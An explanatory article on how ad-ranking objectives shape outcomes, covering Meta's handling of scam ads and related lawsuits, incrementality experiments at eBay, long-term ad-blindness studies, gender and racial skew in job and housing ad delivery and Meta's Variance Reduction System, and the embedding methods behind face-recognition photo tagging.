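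| Viewer | Scam ad's score without penalty | Score with penalty | Winner with penalty | Platform's expected income per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1% | 2.0 cents | 1.0 cent | honest rival | falls from 1.5 to 1.0 cents |
| Has clicked before, 4% | 8.0 cents | 4.0 cents | scam ad | rises from 1.5 to 3.0 cents |

With the penalty, only the tenth viewer sees the scam ad, instead of all ten, and expected clicks on it fall by 69%, from 0.13 to 0.04. But that viewer is the most likely to click the ad, and presumably also the most likely to lose money. The real penalty may have a different form, though subtracting a fixed amount from the score would also show the ad to the people with the highest predicted click rates.

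In this example, the platform's income across the ten viewers falls from 15 cents to 12 cents, but it earns twice as much from the one remaining showing of the scam ad. Horwitz describes the same pattern at Meta, which would sell fewer scam ads but make more money on the ones it sold. Stone said the penalty was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests in the months after the launch found fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. If that is accurate, the penalty wasn't simply a way to profit from fraud.

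Meta found that more than half of the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules against deceptive practices. Meta responded by charging the company more instead of banning it. It told Reuters that it later cut ties with the company, but didn't say when.

### Objective, information or choice

The click objective explains who sees a scam ad better than it explains why the ad is there. If Meta had chosen viewers at random, people who had clicked on scams before wouldn't have received extra ones, but the same fraudsters would have been in the auction. If Meta had banned advertisers at 60% certainty of fraud, it would have removed many of those fraudsters without changing the click model.

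In most places, anyone could open a Meta account that could buy ads with little more than a name and a birthdate, so a banned advertiser could return under a new name. Meta's rules also didn't cover much of what people would recognise as fraud. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, staff found that only 23% broke the company's policies. The rest included ads for fake concert tickets and job ads from scammers posing as large technology companies. A fraud model that learned from those policies would have the same gaps, however accurate it was.

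The clearest evidence that Meta had a choice about scam ads comes from its business in China, where companies can buy ads aimed at people abroad. In December 2025 Horwitz and his colleague Engen Tham reported that a special Meta team had used enforcement tools to cut the share of Chinese ad revenue from scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then asked the team to pause its work and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that Meta had always intended the team to be temporary, and that Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams worldwide, including in China.

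In 2024 Taiwan's regulators told the large platforms to verify the identity of every advertiser, and told Meta to expect a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines for refusing would exceed its total profits in Taiwan, and the company complied. Meta's tests found that verification there and in Singapore immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29%. Taiwan's government reports falls of 96% for investment scams and 94% for impersonation, but it had also introduced an ad-scanning system and a public reporting portal.

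The tests also revealed that when Meta blocked scammers' ads in Taiwan, its systems showed those ads more often to people elsewhere, since many scammers target several countries at once. According to a March 2025 document, the revenue moved to the remaining countries and "this would go for harm as well". This could happen without anyone intending it, because an ad system that optimizes results for an advertiser's budget will spend the money in the markets that remain open.

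Staff therefore concluded that advertisers had to be verified worldwide. They estimated that this would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue from blocking advertisers who remained unverified. Meta planned to announce such a programme in 2025 and then cancelled the announcement. Stone said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other tools. By late 2026 the company's position had changed, and IBTimes UK's *Mark Cuban Says Facebook Knew* reports a target of 90% of ad revenue from verified advertisers by the end of that year. The share was 55% in 2024 and, according to Stone, 70% by December 2025.

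The click model may still contribute to the problem, because ad systems increasingly write and test ads as well as choose who sees them, and the same kind of omission can occur in that work. To test Meta's enforcement, Horwitz bought ads asking people whether they wanted to earn 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. A Meta tool offered ten AI-generated variants, one of which promised a steady weekly income from "our proven system". The tool would have tested each variant and directed his money to whichever performed best. He declined and ran only his own text. More than 20,000 people saw the ads, which got over 100 clicks and three dozen inquiries. If "performed best" means the most clicks or inquiries, the false promise could win for the same reason as the misleading headline.

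### Lawsuits and new figures in 2026

The Reuters documents led to several lawsuits. The attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025 (Hindustan Times, *Meta trouble?*). In April 2026 the Consumer Federation of America filed a class action in Washington, DC, alleging that Meta misled users about safety and hid policies that let known scam ads run (Lennett, 2026, *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Profiting From Widespread Fraud On Its Platforms*). Santa Clara County in California sued in May, seeking penalties and restitution (Fortune, 2026).

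Rhode Island sued Meta over scam ads on 22 October 2026. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes one ad in the complaint that promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and ran in more than 2,000 versions. The state wants Meta to hand over its profits from scam ads and accept a court-appointed monitor. Meta called the suit "unfounded" and said it would fight it, according to Mint's *Why has Rhode Island sued Meta over scam ads*.

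The Santa Clara and Rhode Island suits both allege that Meta's advertising tools helped create scam ads. This could matter legally, because a company that helps write and target an ad has a weaker claim to be a passive host. Michael Yelnosky, a law professor quoted in Biometric Update's *Meta faces growing scrutiny over scam ads in US, Europe and Asia*, says Rhode Island still has to support these allegations with facts and that a court will have to decide.

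These complaints rely heavily on the same Reuters reporting, so they add less evidence than the same number of independent complaints would. The European Commission ran its own investigation. On 3 December 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, it announced that millions of scam ads had been shown billions of times in the European Union. The Commission found that Meta had named scam ads as a risk in each of its first four annual risk assessments while the risk stayed largely the same, according to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026). It also found that users lacked adequate tools for reporting scams. The findings are preliminary, and a final decision against Meta could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Stone wrote that Meta "flat out" rejected the findings.

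In its defence, Meta says it removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. That number can't be compared with the 15 billion a day, which counts showings rather than ads, because a single ad can be shown thousands of times. Removals also rise when there is more fraud to remove. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* contrasts Meta's 134 million removals in part of 2025 with Google's 415 million in 2024, but notes that no platform publishes how common scams are on it. However, an internal Meta review concluded in April 2025 that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google.

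The fall in user reports is more encouraging, but it may mean either that there are fewer scams or that people have stopped bothering to report them. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters who messaged users. Those reports were about messages rather than ads, but people who got no response to them may well have stopped reporting scam ads too.

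### Likely buyers and persuadable buyers

Honest advertisers want sales that wouldn't have happened without the ad, but neither a click nor a purchase records what the person would have done if they hadn't seen it. The difference the ad makes is called its incremental effect.

Two people might see an ad for a coffee machine. Person A already has the shop's website open in another tab, while Person B has never heard of the shop.

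| | Buys without the ad | Buys with the ad | Incremental effect | Sales after 1,000 showings | Sales the ad caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People like A | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 110 | 10 |
| People like B | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 40 | 30 |

A perfect conversion model predicts 0.11 for A and 0.04 for B. If the bid per sale is the same for both, multiplying it by these predictions makes showing the ad to A worth nearly three times as much in the auction as showing it to B, even though the ad raises B's chance of buying by three times as much as it raises A's.

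Suppose the shop makes $20 on each machine and pays $300 for 1,000 showings. Its sales report credits the ads with $2,200 of profit from people like A and $800 from people like B, before the cost of advertising. In fact the ads caused only $200 of profit from people like A, so the shop lost $100 on them. The ads caused $600 of profit from people like B, so the shop made $300 on them. Someone who reads only the report would move the whole budget to people like A.

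Comparing people who saw the ad with people who didn't makes the mistake worse. If the system shows the ad to everyone like A and no one like B, 11% of the people who saw it buy a machine, against 1% of those who didn't. The ad seems to add ten percentage points when it adds one. This comparison becomes more misleading as the system gets better at finding likely buyers.

### What happened when eBay stopped its ads

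Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) measured this problem in a series of large field experiments at eBay, reported in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*. The experiments compared what happened with and without paid search ads, instead of inferring the ads' effect from who clicked them. Nosko and Tadelis worked in eBay's research labs at the time, according to the 2014 working paper.

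The simplest test concerned ads on searches that included eBay's own name. Someone who types "ebay" into a search engine probably already plans to visit eBay, and the ordinary results include a free link to the site. eBay stopped buying these ads on Microsoft's search engine, MSN, and kept buying them on Google. If the ads had been bringing in people who wouldn't otherwise have come, total traffic from MSN should have fallen by about as many clicks as the ads used to get.

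The *Supplement to "Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness"* first estimates that total daily clicks from MSN to eBay were 5.6% lower after the ads stopped. Even if the missing ads caused the whole fall, more than 94% of the clicks arrived anyway. But part of the fall could have been seasonal, so traffic from Google, where the ads continued, provided a comparison. If clicks from Google had also fallen by 5% over the same weeks, the missing ads would account for only about 0.6 percentage points of the fall from MSN. Blake and colleagues concluded that these ads had no measurable short-term benefit.

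Ads on other searches, such as searches for a kind of product, did influence new and infrequent eBay users. But frequent users, whose purchases the ads didn't change, accounted for most of the ad spending, and the average return was negative. In terms of the coffee-machine example, eBay was mostly paying for people like A, with only a few like B. The true returns were a fraction of conventional, non-experimental estimates, because people who click search ads tend to have already decided to buy.

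This is strong evidence about eBay, but unlike most advertisers, eBay was known to nearly everybody and was large enough to detect small effects. A new shop has few regular customers to waste ads on, so its advertising may work much better. The experiments also measured short-term effects, so they can't rule out a slow benefit from people seeing a brand repeatedly. They do show that a company can have detailed records of every click and purchase and still misjudge what its advertising achieves.

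### Training for the difference an ad makes

More data of the same kind can't fix this, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the ad at the same moment. But a platform can get a usable label by withholding the ad at random.

Suppose a coin flip decides whether each eligible person sees the ad. Let $y$ be 1 if the person buys and 0 if not, and define a new label:

$$z = \begin{cases} 2y & \text{if the person saw the ad} \\ -2y & \text{if the person did not} \end{cases}$$

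The value of $z$ for one person means very little. Its average over many similar people is the incremental effect. For people like A, half see the ad and buy with probability 0.11, and half don't see it and buy with probability 0.10, so the average is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(2 \times 0.11) - \tfrac{1}{2}(2 \times 0.10) = 0.01$$

For people like B the same calculation gives 0.03. A model that minimises the squared error between its output and $z$ learns these averages, so it ranks B above A. The fix requires a different label, which only an experiment can supply, but no change to the inputs.

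The main difficulty is noise. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect on people like A at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs about 14,700 people who see the ad and as many who don't. For people like B, it needs about 420 in each group. These numbers are for one ad and one type of person, and a platform has millions of ads. It can pool data from similar ads, but the estimates will still be much rougher than ordinary conversion predictions. By flipping coins, the platform also gives up some showings that an advertiser would have paid for.

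Platforms may also have a financial reason to hesitate. If an advertiser pays $5 for every recorded sale, the platform earns $550 from 1,000 showings to people like A and $200 from 1,000 showings to people like B. If it charged the same price only for sales the ad caused, it would earn $50 and $150. An advertiser who knew the true effects would pay more for each caused sale, so the platform wouldn't necessarily lose in the long run. But it would have to persuade advertisers that it was estimating honestly, and its reports would show far fewer sales.

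This objective would not protect viewers either. Hardly anyone would send money to a fake investment scheme without seeing an ad for it, so nearly every "sale" from a scam ad is incremental. By this measure, scam ads could look like some of the most effective ads on the platform.

### When people learn to ignore ads

The platform's own loss builds up slowly. Companies usually decide whether to make a change by running an A/B test, in which some users get the new version, others get the old one, and engineers compare the results. *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), by Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang of Google, points out that the effect during a test doesn't always predict the final effect, because users change their behaviour once the new version has been around for a while.

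In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) use the term "ads blindness" for when people become less likely to click the ads on Google's results page, and "ads sightedness" for when they become more likely to.

Suppose a results page has two ads, with click rates of 5% and 2%, and each click earns $1. The page earns 7 cents per search. Adding a poor third ad, with a click rate of 1%, raises income to 8 cents, or by 14%, if nothing else changes. But suppose people gradually learn from the extra ad that ads on this page aren't worth looking at, and every click rate eventually falls by 15%. The page then earns 6.8 cents, less than it did with two ads. The company loses money on the third ad if click rates fall by more than 12.5%.

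A short test would miss this. If half of the eventual fall takes two months to appear, only about 15% of it has happened after two weeks. On the last day of a two-week test, the page with three ads would still earn 12% more than the page with two, and the company would probably adopt it. The click model would then retrain on the lower click rates and predict them correctly, so its log loss would not show that the third ad had caused the fall.

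A two-stage experiment can measure this learning by separating changes in people from changes in the ads. For two months, one random group of users sees three ads per page and another sees two. Then both groups see the same two ads. If the first group now clicks 7.5% less often than the second, the difference is due to what the users learned, because the ads and the season are the same for both groups. If two months account for half of the eventual learning, the full effect is a 15% fall in click rate.

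The company can then put both effects into one long-term metric. In its simplest form,

$$\frac{\text{long-term revenue}}{\text{old revenue}} = \frac{\text{revenue in the short test}}{\text{old revenue}} \times (1 + \text{learned change in click rate})$$

With the numbers above, that is $\frac{8}{7} \times 0.85 \approx 0.97$, so the change that looked like a 14% gain is a loss of about 3%.

No company can wait months before every decision, so Hohnhold and colleagues set out to predict long-term effects as well as measure them. One way is to run a few long experiments and find how the learned change relates to something measurable within days, such as the relevance of the extra ads. The company can then use that relationship to predict the long-term effects of new proposals. The prediction is itself a proxy, and it could fail for a kind of ad that the long experiments never included.

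A later blog post, *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), says that Google cut advertising on mobile devices by 50% because of this work. The post explains that a search engine has to go further down its list of available ads to fill more places, so the average ad gets worse. People then gradually look at ads less, click less and come back less often. Showing fewer ads earned Google less at first but more over time.

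That is a large change for a company to make to its main source of income, which suggests that Google believed its own measurements. It doesn't show that every platform runs twice as many ads as it should, because the cut applied to mobile search and the gain depended on which ads Google removed. Removing a good ad loses clicks without teaching people anything useful. The evidence that fewer ads were better for business also comes from inside the company, since Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang worked in the search ads group.

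Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, varied how many ads LinkedIn members saw and tracked how their behaviour changed over time. They describe revenue and members' engagement with the feed as objectives that often conflict, which is less optimistic than the Google paper's subtitle, "It's Good for Users and Business". Both can be right, since someone searching for running shoes may welcome an ad for them, while a person reading news from former colleagues probably didn't come for ads.

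Facebook has run an even longer experiment. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis says the ideal way to measure what ads do to users is to switch ads on and off at random over a long period, because people can take a while to adjust. He found that such an experiment had already been running for nine years inside Facebook's system for A/B tests. Platforms like Facebook run thousands of these tests a day and keep a "holdout" group of users away from all the changes to measure their combined longer-term effect.

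A long-term metric like Google's captures harm to users only when the harm changes their later behavior. If someone clicks a useless ad and learns to skip the next one, future revenue falls, so the metric reflects the harm. It does not capture the harm when someone loses money to a fake investment scheme but keeps clicking on similar ads.

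## How predicted clicks skew who is shown job, housing and credit ads

Not being shown an ad can also harm people. If a warehouse's job ad never reaches a woman who would have applied, the click log has no row for her, so she has no effect on the loss. The same is true of ads for a flat she could have rented or a loan she could have taken out. US law prohibits discrimination in advertising for jobs, housing and credit, so researchers have studied these ads most closely.

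### Targeting and delivery

The advertiser sets an ad's targeting, meaning who is eligible to see it, such as all adults in North Carolina. The platform controls delivery, meaning which of those people see it. An advertiser may target a million people but have the budget for only a few thousand showings, so the platform shows the ad to almost none of the people who are eligible.

Public criticism started with targeting. In 2016, ProPublica reporters bought Facebook housing ads that excluded people by "ethnic affinity", and Facebook later stopped advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination through optimization* that these limits don't apply to delivery, the platform's selection of who in the audience sees an ad. The limits may make delivery matter more, because advertisers who can't target narrowly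 choose larger audiences, which gives the platform more people to pick from.

Suppose an employer targets a job ad at equal numbers of men and women and bids $1.00 a click. The model predicts a click rate of 1.2% for the men and 0.8% for the women, and both predictions are correct. The auction multiplies the bid by the predicted rate, so the ad is worth 1.2 cents for a man and 0.8 cents for a woman. If the best rival ad is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 2 cents, the job ad wins 60% of the auctions for men and 40% of those for women. With equal numbers of auctions for each, 60% of the ad's showings go to men.

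The skew depends on the competing ads as well as the predictions. If the best rival ad is worth between 0.7 and 1.3 cents, the same job ad wins 83% of auctions for men and 17% for women. If the rival is always worth exactly 1 cent, no woman sees the job ad. The employer didn't ask for this skew, and the model made no error. The skew can arise even if the model isn't given anyone's gender, because any input that differs between men and women, such as the pages they follow, can produce the same predictions.

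### Comparing two ads that differ only in content

Outsiders can't see the predictions or the auctions. They might see that 60% of the people who saw an ad were men, but that could be because more men were online that day. A paired-ad audit controls for this by running two ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. The ads differ only in their content, such as the picture or the job on offer. Both face the same mix of people online and the same competition from other advertisers, so a difference between the audiences they reach points to how the platform treats their content.

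Ali and colleagues spent over $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads to test this. In one pair, one ad was for bodybuilding and the other was for cosmetics. When the ads had a link but no text or picture, men made up 48% of the bodybuilding ad's audience and 40% of the cosmetics ad's. When the researchers added pictures, over 75% of the people who saw the bodybuilding ad were men and over 90% of those who saw the cosmetics ad were women. Adding headlines and text changed the audiences much less.

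They then advertised 11 kinds of job, with five different pictures for each, and asked Facebook to optimise for clicks. The audience for the lumber job ads was 90% male and 72% white. Ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and ads for taxi drivers reached an audience that was 75% Black. The audience for the janitor ads was over 65% female and over 75% Black.

Facebook reported the gender of the people reached but not their race, so the researchers had to infer it. Using North Carolina's public voter records, which list each voter's race, they built an audience of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. They could then tell viewers' probable race from Facebook's reports on where people saw the ads. In the job tests, however, a local difference could look like a racial one, for example if people around Charlotte respond more to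 taxi jobs than people around Raleigh.

The housing tests avoided this problem by running every ad twice, with the places swapped the second time, so geography doesn't explain the racial skew in housing ads. White users made up an estimated 27% of the audience for luxury rentals and 49% of the audience for cheap houses to buy. There was little skew by gender. Ali and colleagues caution that other lumber or housing ads might reach different people.

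### Skew before anyone has clicked

The skew in these tests was there from the start, which suggests that early clicks did not cause it. Early clicks could cause a skew if, for example, men happened to click a new ad more often in its first hour and the system learned to show it to men. In one experiment, the researchers let the bodybuilding and cosmetics ads run for about six and a half hours and then swapped their pictures. Within an hour the gender proportions had reversed, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

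Another experiment by Ali and colleagues gave clearer evidence. They took five pictures that would stereotypically interest men and five that would stereotypically interest women, and made them 98% transparent, so people saw a white square but a computer could still read the image. Among US users in general, men made up about 60% of the audience for the invisible "male" pictures and about 45% for the invisible "female" ones. The visible versions of the same pictures produced nearly the same split.

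Facebook's software was almost certainly classifying the pictures and using the result to choose an audience, because viewers can't have responded to a difference they couldn't see. A click model has to do something like this with a new ad, since it has no clicks on that ad to learn from and relies on how people responded to similar ads. Its prediction for a job ad with a picture of a lumber yard draws on clicks on other ads with similar pictures.

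### The price of reaching women

Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found a skew that seems to have had a different cause. For *Algorithmic bias?* (2019), they ran an ad for careers in science and technology with targeting meant to be gender-neutral, and more men than women saw it. Predicted interest is a poor explanation, because Facebook had more female than male users and, as Ali and colleagues recount, the women were more likely to click. Lambrecht and Tucker suggested that women cost more to reach because other advertisers compete harder for them, so a careers ad with a modest bid loses more of the auctions to show ads to women.

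For this to happen, rival advertisers must gain more from a female viewer than the careers advertiser does, for example because they bid more for each click from a woman. High click rates among women wouldn't be enough. If women clicked every ad 50% more often than men, the careers ad would be worth 50% more when the viewer was a woman, but so would rival ads, and its chance of winning wouldn't change.

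An auditor can separate the effect of price from that of prediction by changing one thing at a time. To see the effect of price, she keeps the ad the same and changes the budget. Suppose the ad has the same predicted click rate for everybody, and the best rival ad is worth between 0 and 2 cents when the viewer is a man and between 0.5 and 2.5 cents when the viewer is a woman, with every value in each range equally likely.

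| Value of the ad per showing | Auctions won for men | Auctions won for women | Men's share of showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 cent | 50% | 25% | 67% |
| 2.0 cents | 100% | 75% | 57% |
| 2.5 cents | 100% | 100% | 50% |

If price causes the skew, a larger budget should raise the share of women in the audience. Ali and colleagues ran one ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50, and men's share of the audience fell from over 55% at the lowest budgets to under 45% at the highest.

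To isolate the effect of prediction, the auditor keeps the budget fixed and changes the ad's content, as in the paired audits. The premium for reaching women is then the same for both ads, so it alone can't explain why lumber jobs are shown mostly to men and cashier jobs mostly to women. The premium and prediction can both skew delivery at once, but content had a much larger effect in these tests. Changing the budget moved the men's share by a little over ten percentage points, while changing the picture could move it by more than sixty.

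A platform that stopped using predicted clicks for job ads could still show those ads to fewer women than men, because other advertisers could outbid employers in the auction for ad space shown to women.

### Jobs that need the same qualifications

Platforms can argue that more men than women in the audience may be qualified to fell trees, in which case the delivery system is finding suitable candidates. This could also work as a legal defence, because US employment law allows employers to prefer some applicants on the basis of genuine occupational requirements.

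Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tested for discrimination by pairing ads for jobs that need similar qualifications but that men and women hold in different proportions. They paired delivery driver ads from Domino's, where 98% of drivers are men according to a British pay report, with ads from Instacart, where more than half are women. They also paired software engineering ads from Nvidia with ads from Netflix, which employs a larger share of women in technical jobs, and sales ads from a car dealership with ads from a jeweller. They ran each pair at the same time and to the same audience, on Facebook and on LinkedIn, and repeated each test on three audiences.

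On Facebook, the audiences differed significantly by gender in all nine trials. In the driver and engineer tests, the ads reached relatively more women when the employer already had more women in the job. On LinkedIn, only one of nine trials found a significant difference, and it barely crossed the threshold for significance.

The test of significance compares the share of women among the viewers of the first ad, $s_1$, with the share among the viewers of the second, $s_2$:

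$$Z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{s(1-s)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here $s$ is the share of women across both ads, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of viewers. Imana and colleagues counted a difference as significant if $Z$ was above 1.96. In one LinkedIn trial, women accounted for 232 of 426 showings (54.5%) of the Instacart ad and 233 of 474 showings (49.2%) of the Domino's ad, counting only viewers whose gender the researchers could infer. $Z$ is about 1.6.

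LinkedIn passed that trial even though there was a gap of five percentage points in the expected direction. With samples of this size, the true gap must be about nine points for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The LinkedIn results are much stronger evidence against skew as large as Facebook's, where $Z$ was 11 or more in the sales tests, than against a small skew.

The researchers also repeated the Facebook tests with the ads' goal changed from conversions to reach, meaning as many viewers as possible. The gaps were smaller, but they were still significant in seven of the nine trials. An employer who asks for applicants may therefore add to the skew without knowing it, but Facebook's system produced some skew even when the goal was reach.

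### Whether delivery should follow interest

Much skew is harmless, and some is useful. When Ali and colleagues advertised lists of the year's best albums, the audience was 45% white for the general list, 80% white for the country list and 13% white for the hip-hop list. If tastes really differ this way, the system kept many people from seeing ads that wouldn't have interested them. The researchers say that this could be relevance prediction working as intended, and that skew isn't wrong in itself.

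A defender of the platforms can make the same argument about jobs, that if fewer women than men click on ads for lumber work, showing those ads equally to both sexes wastes the employer's money and many women's attention. The qualification-controlled audits don't refute this, because they didn't measure interest. Driving for Instacart and Domino's may require the same skills but differ in hours, pay or company, and women may prefer one of them for good reasons.

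But the audits do change what the defence has to claim. Facebook can't say that the skew in these tests merely reflected who was able to do the work. It would have to say that people should hear about jobs according to how similar people have responded to similar ads. For album lists that is fine. For jobs it tends to preserve whatever division of labour already exists, and US law, as Imana and colleagues read it, accepts qualifications as a justification but not a history of engagement that happens to follow gender. (It is unsettled whether the law on job advertising applies to platforms at all.)

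People also have less chance to correct a wrong guess about them than they did with newspaper advertising. Someone who wanted to see the jobs advertised to another group could buy that group's newspaper. When Facebook's system predicts that a woman is unlikely to click on an ad for lumber work, neither she nor the employer trying to reach her knows that she has missed it. Her predicted click rate may be right on average for people with similar records but quite wrong for her.

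### The Variance Reduction System

In 2022 the US government sued Meta over the targeting and delivery of housing ads and settled the case at once. According to Audacy's *Meta changes ad algorithm system as part of DOJ settlement*, the Justice Department alleged that Meta used information related to sex and race to predict which ads were relevant to which users. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing and agreed to pay $115,054, the largest civil penalty the law allowed.

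The penalty was trivial for Meta, but the company also had to change how it delivers housing ads. It built the Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain the calculation in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. For each group $g$, let $E_g$ be the group's share of all the ads of any kind that the eligible audience saw over the past 30 days, and let $D_g$ be its share of the showings of this particular ad. Then

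$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |E_g - D_g|$$

If men normally get 45% of the showings in the audience but 60% of the showings of one housing ad, the variance (not the statistical measure of the same name) is 0.15, meaning 15% of the ad's showings would have to move from men to women to match the usual split. Meta uses the gender that people state on their profiles and estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes.

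While an ad is running, the system measures its variance repeatedly and multiplies the advertiser's bid to make the ad more or less likely to win the auction. The component that decides whether to raise or lower the bid doesn't receive the viewer's sex or race. It uses the latest variance and a numerical summary of the viewer to predict which change would bring the ad closer to its target. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if this works, the result is the same as if Meta had used sex and race directly.

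Different sets of multipliers can produce the same balance, and some are better than others. Suppose there are 1,000 auctions for each sex in the earlier example, where men had a click rate of 1.2% and women 0.8%.

| Change to the bids | Showings to men | Showings to women | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 400 | 10.4 |
| Lower for men by a sixth, raise for women by a quarter | 500 | 500 | 10.0 |
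| Lower for men by a third, leave unchanged for women | 400 | 400 | 8.0 |

Under the settlement's formula, both adjustments bring the variance to zero if the normal split is even. The first gives women 100 more showings and reduces the employer's clicks by 4%. The second removes 200 showings to men without adding any to women, which is known as levelling down.

Of the housing ads shown at least 1,000 times, 91.7% must have a variance by gender of 10% or less, and 81% must have a variance by estimated race of 10% or less. A consultancy, Guidehouse, checks Meta's figures every four months. Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer, subject to the government's consent. Meta also pays Guidehouse and supplies the totals it checks. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the agreement on these targets put Meta under court oversight and regular review through 27 June 2026.

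### What the system did to real ads

Imana and colleagues ran the first independent test of the system. They couldn't switch it off for a genuine housing ad without breaking Meta's rules, so they used ads for other things, including a hair product, golf and two universities, and switched it on for one copy of each by declaring that copy a housing ad. Each copy had a $20 budget and ran for a day. In all 18 tests by race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it.

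That is a large effect, though part of the measurement is circular. The researchers didn't know the normal share of showings that Meta uses as a baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the ads that ran with the system on, and ads tend to be close to their own average. The test shows convincingly that the system pulls very different ads towards the same racial mix, but it is weaker evidence that the mix is the right one. There was little to fix on gender, since 15 of 18 ads were already below 5%.

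Meta also applies the system to job and credit ads, which the settlement didn't require, but there it changed the audience much less than it did for housing ads. The hair-product ad's audience was 60–65% Black with no declaration, 43–44% when the ad was declared as housing, and 55–60% when it was declared as a job or credit ad. These figures come from a single ad run on three audiences, so the exact size of the differences may not generalise. Still, the housing result shows that the system could make a stronger correction, and it did so only in the category where a court could enforce it.

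Across the 36 pairs of ads, the copies with Meta's balancing system on reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the advertiser paid 12% more to reach 1,000 people. For the hair product, four of six comparisons showed levelling down, meaning that both groups saw the ad less.

Other problems come from the settlement's terms. Variance counts showings instead of people, so an ad that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times scores as perfectly balanced. Each ad also counts equally toward the targets, however many people it reaches. Using about 33,000 political ads with 1.3 billion total showings, Imana and colleagues calculated that if Meta used its 19% allowance for race on the largest ads, 79% of showings would go uncorrected. They have no evidence that Meta does this, but a reviewer who checks only the share of ads within the limit wouldn't notice.

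The extra cost seems avoidable. The researchers also split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and compared the results with a single $20 campaign under Meta's system. In the great majority of comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in every group at a lower cost per person. Equal budgets don't guarantee that each group is shown the ad equally often. Few landlords know the race of the people in their target audience, but Meta could split the budget for them using the estimates of race it already makes.

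## How a photo service learns to put names to faces

Like an ad system, a photo service that suggests names for faces combines a trained model with a decision rule. Choices people make after training largely determine how often the suggestions are wrong and how much those errors matter.

### From a photo to a suggested name

Suppose Maya uploads a picture from a birthday party. Software finds each face, crops it out and aligns it so that the eyes, nose and mouth sit in roughly the same places in every crop. *DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes a Facebook system that located six points on the face, then 67 more, and used a 3D model to turn the face towards the camera. On a standard test of whether two photos show the same person, the system was right 87.9% of the time without alignment and 94.3% with a simpler 2D alignment. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin,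 2015) describes a Google system that used little more than a tight crop. It was trained on far more data, with 100 to 200 million faces of about 8 million people, compared with 4.4 million faces of 4,030 people for Facebook's system.

A neural network then converts the crop into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Google's had 128 numbers and took up 128 bytes. Write $f(a)$ for the embedding of picture $a$. The service compares two faces by the squared distance between their embeddings:

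$$D(a,b) = \lVert f(a)-f(b)\rVert^2$$

Google scaled every embedding to length 1, so $D$ runs from 0 for identical embeddings to 4 for opposite ones. Two faces count as a match if $D$ is no greater than the threshold. In one set of difficult examples, with large changes of pose and lighting, a threshold of 1.1 classified every pair correctly.

If the closest stored face is within the threshold and belongs to Maya's friend Ana, the service suggests "Ana". Maya can accept the name, reject it or ignore it, and the service can record what she does.

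### Three ways to train an embedding

Taigman and colleagues trained their network as a classifier that had to say which of the 4,030 people a face belonged to. If $o_h$ is the network's raw score for person $h$, and $k$ is the right person, then

$$p_k = \frac{e^{o_k}}{\sum_h e^{o_h}}, \qquad L = -\log p_k$$

This is the log loss from click prediction, with 4,030 possible answers instead of two. The loss is 0.105 if the model gives the right person a probability of 90%, and 4.6 if it gives her 1%.

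Maya's friends are almost certainly not among the 4,030 people the network was trained to identify, so its answers are no use to her. Engineers therefore remove the final layer after training and use the output of an earlier layer as the embedding. The features that distinguish those 4,030 people also distinguish others. On test photos of celebrities who weren't in the training data, the best combination of networks was right 97.35% of the time, close to the 97.53% that people scored.

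Classification shapes the distances between embeddings only indirectly. Schroff and colleagues trained the distances themselves, with the triplet loss. Each example has an anchor face $a$, another picture $p$ of the same person, and a picture $n$ of somebody else:

$$L = \max\bigl(0,\; D(a,p) - D(a,n) + \alpha\bigr)$$

The margin $\alpha$ is 0.2. If two pictures of Ana are 0.5 apart and a stranger's picture is 0.6 from the first, the loss is 0.1, and training moves Ana's pictures closer together and the stranger's farther away. If the stranger's picture is 0.7 or more from the first, the loss is zero and the triplet has no effect on training.

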